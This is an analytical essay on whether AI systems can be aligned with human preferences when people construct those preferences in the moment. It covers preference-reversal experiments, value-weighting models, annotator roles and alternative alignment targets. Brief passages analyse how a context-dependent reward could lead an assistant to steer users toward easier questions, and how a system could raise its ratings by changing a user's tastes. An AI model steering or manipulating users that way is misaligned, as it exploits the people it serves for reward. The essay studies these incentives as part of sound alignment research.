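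Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality, the assumption that many apparent biases come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. The assumption would provide a principled reason to trust some answers over others, so premise 4 holds only for data without such an assumption. But the system would then be estimating what people would prefer if they thought harder, and there may be no single answer to that question either. Lichtenstein's student, for example, never found a consistent set of answers that he accepted.

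A developer could instead average over contexts. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes, so her choice can determine which response counts as weakly preferred. In the earlier example, A won 60% of the comparisons but only 40% of the ratings. A would win 55% of the time overall if she used three comparisons for every rating, but only 45% if she used three ratings for every comparison.

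### Two meanings of "constructed"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite psychologists to support the claim that people construct their preferences, but they use "construct" in a different sense from the psychologists. Slovic thinks people can construct a preference from cues that give them no reason to prefer anything. The back cover of *The Construction of Preference*, which he edited with Lichtenstein, describes people using "whatever cues are available", even misleading ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mean that people compute preferences from their reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health.

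*Values and preferences* (2011), a review article, makes a related distinction between two meanings of "constructed". If it means that a preference changes with context, people construct all their preferences, because context influences nearly every part of choosing. If it means that people calculate a preference while choosing, they do this to different degrees, depending on their goals, mental limits and experience. The first definition makes premise 2 true but fairly harmless, because a system could easily learn, for example, that someone wants soup in January and ice cream in July.

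The casino results are poor evidence that people compute preferences from values. Asking a player for a price in chips may lead her to give the prize more weight, but it gives her no reason to care more about it. Her price suggests that she had no stored answer to report, but it doesn't show that she worked one out from what she cares about.

The road-safety experiment fits the idea better. People presumably cared about both lives and money in every version of the task, but the weight they gave to each changed. Slovic also discusses a theory that different ways of asking bring different reasons to mind, so his account partly overlaps with that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The psychological evidence therefore supports their view for some reversals but not all.

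The two accounts call for different remedies. If an answer came from an irrelevant cue, a developer should remove the cue or discard the answer, because there may be nothing more to learn from it. If it came from the annotator's values, a system might be able to learn those values and use them to predict what she would prefer in other situations.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of how people get from values to choices. First, a person evaluates each option separately by each of her values. Then she commensurates the values, which means weighing them against each other to produce an ordering. Finally, she uses that ordering to decide what to do.

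Suppose a writer shows a chatbot her short story, and an annotator, Maya, judges two replies. Maya gives reply A a 9 for honesty and a 4 for kindness, and reply B a 6 for honesty and an 8 for kindness. If the writer is about to send the story to a publisher, Maya might weight honesty at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3. If the writer is a child, Maya might weight honesty at 0.4 and kindness at 0.6.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Total for the publisher case | Total for the child |
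|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 4 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0 |
| Reply B | 6 | 8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 |

Maya prefers A in the first case and B in the second, although her evaluations of the replies have not changed. Her preference switches from A to B when the weight on honesty falls below 4/7, or about 0.57.

A system that learned only her two choices could not rank a third reply, C, which she would score 7 for both honesty and kindness. A system that had learned her evaluations and weights could calculate that C gets 7.0 in both cases, which puts it between A and B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as the advantage of learning values instead of orderings alone.

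The model doesn't require a weighted sum. Maya might insist on a minimum of 5 for kindness and then choose the most honest reply that qualifies, which would rule out A. She might also be unable to weigh the values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. The model can then leave the options unranked, which is impossible if each option is given a single reward number.

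They offer this as a way to model people and do not claim that everyone goes through three stages for every decision. Habits can store the results of earlier thinking. They also allow that reasons might justify people's actions without causing them. This makes the model harder to test, because an experiment on what causes choices would not refute an account of what justifies them.

The example also assumes that Maya's 9 and 4 stay fixed, which may be wrong. Harmfulness is the kind of evaluation the first stage should produce, yet some PluriHarms annotators gave very different harm scores to the same request when it was reworded. People may also mean different things by the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent, so checking whether they repeat their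 answers would not reveal the difference.

Very general values do seem more stable. Kanwal and Tran cite research that finds a small set of them, including security, achievement and benevolence, across many cultures. They describe these values as relatively persistent, but also report that values change between generations and over people's lives. A larger problem is that general values leave most choices open. Someone can care about benevolence all her life and still not know whether A or B is the more benevolent reply. Her values would have to be specific enough to rank the replies and stable enough not to change with the question, and I don't think the evidence shows that they are both.

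### A separate reward for each context

Since Maya's weights depend on the context, a developer might let the reward function depend on it too. The system would learn one ordering for people submitting to publishers and another for children. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for systems of limited scope. But if a system plans across contexts, a context-dependent reward function gives it an incentive to steer the user from one context to another.

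Suppose an assistant earns an average reward of 0.9 for a trivia question and 0.5 for a tax question, because tax questions are harder to answer well. If a user asks five of each, its total reward is 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.0. If it can get her to ask ten trivia questions instead, it earns 9.0. It has followed her preferences within each context, but it has also gained reward by steering her away from tax questions. A chatbot that optimises each answer separately would have no incentive to do this.

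The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 might not even mean anything, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. A developer could add 10 to the score of every trivia answer, and the scores would predict the annotators' choices equally well. But the assistant would have a much stronger incentive to steer people towards trivia.

As a possible solution, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between different sequences of contexts. An assistant built this way would try to answer five trivia questions and five tax questions as well as possible, but would not rank that sequence against ten trivia questions. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

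### What annotators' judgments are for

Annotators usually judge how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a response follows the user's instructions, not what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind". Someone can judge that a reply is a good soufflé recipe without wanting a soufflé. They conclude that developers are wrong to describe RLHF as aligning a chatbot with people's preferences. In practice, the chatbot learns a standard, such as harmlessness, using annotators' answers as evidence, and that standard is the alignment target.

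This distinction limits what the five-step argument can show. If Maya's preference is the target, a change in her answer changes what the system ought to do. But if her answer is evidence about a standard, the change may only be a measurement error, and a developer can ask which wording measures the standard better. Unstable preferences can therefore still be useful evidence, provided there is a standard for them to be evidence of.

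*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can have. Coyne does not discuss constructed preferences, but the strength of the objection depends on the role.

In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, says that the researchers were aligning it "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They preferred to hire annotators who agreed with them. In this model, an annotator whose answer depends on the wording of the question has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her. But in hard cases the designers may also construct their preferences when asked. Their one advantage over a crowd of annotators is that they can discuss a case, settle on a rule and write it down.

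In the evidence model, annotators help designers find something out. The objection has little force when the question is whether a medication dose is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and designers can check the annotators against medical knowledge. It has much more force when annotators provide evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether repeating an offensive song lyric is acceptable. If people form their views on this when someone asks, different questions may produce different community standards, and there is no separate fact to check them against.

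In the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and thinks this model suits politically controversial questions. It does not matter much if they form their preferences while deciding, just as jurors are supposed to reach their verdict during the trial. Who writes the question matters more, because a developer who knows that one wording will produce a ban and another will not can get the result she wants while appearing to leave the decision to the public.

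Many annotation tasks do not make clear which of these roles annotators have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, an annotator could apply company policy, community standards or her own judgment. If annotators read the instructions differently, the developer cannot tell whether to correct an answer that changes with the wording as a mistake or respect it as a decision.

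## Replies and alternative targets

Some defenders of preference learning reply that people do have stable preferences once they have had practice or a system has corrected for their errors. Other researchers accept that people construct many of their preferences, and they look for a different alignment target.

### Practice, feedback and penalties

The economist Charles Plott, whose 1979 experiments with David Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, and that they find out what they want with repetition, feedback and something at stake. If Plott is right, the casino bets show only how beginners behave, and a developer could solve the problem by giving annotators enough practice before recording their answers.

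Two market experiments seem to support this. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes how Chu and Chu (1990) used the money pump on real participants. People soon stopped giving answers that cost them money, and they stayed consistent on new pairs of bets. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), people priced bets in a repeated auction. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. The auction seems to have mattered as well as the repetition, because the results differed when people priced the bets individually five times.

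In *Preference Reversals: The Impact of Truth-Revealing Monetary Incentives*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that, when participants had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus error fitted the data as well as any model could. But a good fit to the overall pattern of answers doesn't show where the preferences came from.

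A money pump takes money from people who give conflicting answers, whichever answer is wrong. Ruth could stop losing money by pricing the long shot below the safe bet, or by choosing the long shot from now on. Either way, her answers would look like a stable preference, whether she had discovered it or adopted it to avoid losing money. Loomes and colleagues report that in a 2003 study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, people mostly adapted by lowering their prices for long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that people who had been through the money pump also put lower prices on unlikely prizes in unrelated tasks. These people may have learned that they overvalue such bets, or just that it is safer to price them low.

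Auctions can also directly influence the prices people ask. Suppose five people ask 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 chips for a long shot. In a second-price selling auction, the person with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask, which is 6. If everyone takes this price as a hint and moves their ask halfway towards it, the new asks are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the median drops from 8 to 7. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping. It should lower the prices of long shots most, because people are less sure what a small chance of a large prize is worth. Reversals would then become rarer even if no one had discovered anything about their own preferences. In Cox and Grether's auctions, people's asks did follow earlier market prices.

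To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues ran auctions in which the median ask or bid set the price. Over six rounds, 175 students traded a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4, and at the end they chose between the two. In the first round of selling, 49 students priced the long shot higher but chose the safer bet, and 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, a slight rise in the total from 59 to 61. The figures for buying hardly changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. Market prices had settled by then, so a few more rounds would probably not have removed the reversals. The same practice did shrink a different anomaly, the gap between what people will pay for a bet and what they demand to give it up.

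People can also become more consistent without penalties. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested 84 students on unpleasant noises, about which they were unlikely to have preferences already. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Some students began by reading about the noises or listening to them. Others began with either hard choices between noises, which involved a real trade-off, or easy ones, in which one option was plainly worse. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises. In every group except the hard-choice group, people's choices came to match their final ratings better during the session. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest, although the groups' total numbers of inconsistencies did not differ significantly.

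The students who started with easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who started with hard ones, but no more consistent. An annotator who trains on easy comparisons might likewise gain confidence without becoming more reliable. These students formed their preferences about the noises during the session, so consistency after practice does not show that a preference existed before the practice.

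If constructed preferences fade quickly, people may still have stable preferences underneath. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate job features, such as a cubicle or a short commute, and then to choose between two imaginary job offers. After the choice, the students' ratings shifted to favour the job they had picked. A week later the ratings had returned to their starting levels, and in a second experiment they did so within 15 minutes in three of four groups. The shifts exaggerated existing preferences but did not reverse them.

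This suggests that people have a baseline to return to, at least for familiar things like commutes. However, the students' ratings of how much each kind of feature mattered, on a scale from 0 to 8, did not all return to baseline. For features on which their chosen job did badly, the average fell from 5.7 to 4.6 and was only 4.8 a week later. A developer could ask annotators again after a break to avoid the temporary exaggeration. But this would not remove preference reversals, since a person can give the same price and make the same conflicting choice every time.

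### Modelling the error

A developer might instead accept inconsistent answers, model how people go wrong and correct for their errors. Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of known biases may be incomplete, and that other researchers have therefore proposed learning people's biases and preferences together from their behaviour.

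Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's preferences. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation. A pair of p and R fits the evidence if p(R) = π, and for any R, some planner makes this true. Ruth's answers, for example, have at least four explanations.

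| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The safe bet more than the long shot | She chooses well but overprices long shots |
| To give exactly the answers she gave | She always does what she wants |
| Nothing | She gives these answers anyway |
| The long shot more than the safe bet | She acts against her own wants, with the same pricing error |

More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what she would do in every situation.

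When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour. "She wants to do whatever she does" and "she wants nothing" add only a line or two to that information. The sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which bets she overprices and by how much. Its opposite, in which she acts against her own wants, is the same program with two minus signs added. Choosing by simplicity would therefore favour the two empty explanations over the sensible one, and could not separate the sensible one from its opposite.

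The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proof covers only languages that meet a reasonableness condition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal because an AI system has to act on what it thinks Ruth wants. If it accepted the fourth explanation, it would give her the long shot.

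Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they err, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest. But a developer cannot simply ask people which of their answers were mistakes, because judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

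This approach still assumes that Ruth has a true reward function, however hard it is to find. In 2016, Sugden and two other economists, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, questioned that assumption. They argued that economists who correct for biases imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Suppose someone takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the display, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with perfect attention, memory and logic, she might feel more like eating whatever she saw first. Removing her errors would therefore not necessarily leave a single ranking of cake and fruit.

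Subtraction works best when a person is mistaken about something other than her own preferences. If someone with a peanut allergy orders satay without knowing that it contains peanuts, a waiter who knows both facts should not treat her order as evidence of what she wants. Ruth made no such mistake about the bets.

### Informed and reflective preferences

The satay example suggests another target, which is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe ways for an AI system to estimate this, for example by modelling a user who has false beliefs or is still learning what she likes. If a person changes her mind because she has learned something, there is good reason to replace her earlier preference with the later one.

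But facts alone do not settle how to weigh lives against money. A person has to reflect on that, and her conclusion may depend on which arguments she hears, in what order, and when she stops. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds.

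The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same problem for medicine in a 1991 paper that Slovic discusses. In shared decision making, a doctor supplies information and leaves the decision to the patient. If the patient forms her preference while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct it. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple guidelines for doing so.

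Reflection can still improve the evidence. If a patient reaches the same decision after talking to a surgeon, a family doctor and someone who has had the operation, her decision is a better guide than her first reaction, because the three conversations could have led her to different decisions but didn't. A further problem is that no one can check an AI system's prediction of the result of reflection if the person never reflects.

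Some changes in preference have little to do with being better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who drift into new values, adopt them deliberately or adapt to oppressive conditions. Someone who has stopped wanting an education because no one would let her have one is not better informed than before. The goal of serving informed preferences therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a system should serve her earlier preference or her later one.

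### Keeping only what survives every way of asking

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that relies on agreement. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. They defined it for choices, but a developer could extend the idea to prices and ratings. Suppose someone's answers about three options are:

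Choice: A ≻ B ≻ C

Pricing: B ≻ A ≻ C

The order of A and B changes, but both always rank above C. An AI system that acted only on consistent rankings would avoid C and leave the choice between A and B to the person. It could store a range of scores for each option, say 6 to 8 for A, 5 to 9 for B and 1 to 3 for C, and choose between two options only when their ranges do not overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such ranges as one way to represent incomplete preferences.

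The rule does not require anyone to say whether choice or pricing shows the true preference. For choices, it also rules out money pumps. Suppose its rankings were circular, so that a person never chose B when she could have A, never chose C when she could have B, and never chose A when she could have C. She could not choose any of them when offered all three, so if she does choose one, the rankings cannot be circular.

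The drawback is that each new way of asking can only remove rankings. If one badly worded survey leads people to put C above A, the system can no longer rank those two either. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options, but someone has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding. Without such exclusions, few rankings may remain, given how often ratings and comparisons disagreed in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

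The rule also gives no guidance on the hard cases, which are often the ones where people want help. Handing the decision back to the user is not neutral either. If an assistant displays A and B and asks her to pick one, she will tend to pick A because she was asked for a choice rather than a price. The assistant has respected her right to decide, but it has still influenced her decision by how it asked.

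### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with norms for its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows the user's preferences. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help her harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but its standard of good assistance does not change whenever her answers about what she wants change.

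Developers already rely on written norms to some extent. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a few absolute rules but mostly describes values and relies on the model to use good judgment. It also refers back to preferences. For instance, whether it is acceptable for a user to rely on Claude depends partly on whether she would endorse doing so on reflection.

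One objection is that someone has to decide what a good assistant would do. If developers ask the public, the answers may depend on the wording of the question, just as preferences do. The PluriHarms annotators judged harmfulness, the sort of standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, and their scores still changed when the researchers reworded a request. Asking "Which reply would a good assistant give?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?" does not avoid this dependence on wording.

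Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a norm gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it affects, or from a justification that none of them could reasonably reject, rather than from matching opinions people already held. People can have a good reason to follow a rule of driving on the left without having preferred the left beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI model that generates copyrighted stories. Copyright holders might still deserve a veto, because respecting people includes taking their claims to their own work seriously. This reason would be just as good if rewording the question raised the majority from 60% to 80%.

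This is a good reply when people actually negotiate, or can at least examine and challenge the reasons for a rule, but it is weaker otherwise. Since real negotiation takes a lot of resources, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let developers use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But a developer can only predict such an agreement from evidence about what people accept, and much of that evidence comes from asking them. How persuasive people find a reason may also depend on who presents it and how. Public justification lets people challenge a constructed judgment, but it does not guarantee that they will all reach the same judgment.

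### Building preferences on purpose

If asking people about their preferences shapes their answers anyway, the person asking could try to shape them well. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this in 1993 for surveys on how much people would pay to protect the environment. They wanted survey designers to act more like architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", and less like archaeologists. To value a wetland, a designer might ask separately about wildlife, flood protection and local jobs, help people decide how much each one matters, and then combine the answers, instead of asking for a single price.

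People should be able to follow the process and defend it, but the result does not have to match a hidden preference. The designer still has a lot of influence. If she lists three benefits of protecting the wetland and only one cost, people may give the benefits more weight than if she had combined them into one.

An AI assistant could guide people through such a process, but its training might reward it for steering them towards a particular result. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed systems that influence the preferences they serve. Suppose a user of a news app rates serious reports 6 out of 10 and celebrity clips 3, but would rate the clips 9 after watching them for a month. An app that maximises whatever ratings she gives at the time will do better by changing her taste. An app that sticks to her original ratings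 has no such incentive, but it would also ignore a change she welcomed, such as learning to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

Kanwal and Tran think alignment should mainly be about governing this influence. In their model, a system's actions change both the world and the person's preferences. The aim is for her preferences to develop acceptably, which means that they stay coherent and well grounded in evidence, that she endorses them on reflection, and that the system does not manipulate her. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions already shape some preferences deliberately, for example through moral education and public-health work on smoking.

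Reflective endorsement is harder to apply as a requirement here than it was for informed preferences. An assistant that can change what someone wants may also change what she would endorse, so her approval afterwards is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable. Her approval beforehand would be better evidence, but people cannot always judge a new interest before trying it. Schools and health campaigns face the same difficulty, but parents can read a curriculum and voters can object to an advertisement. An assistant influences each user in private conversations, where others have much less chance to notice and object.
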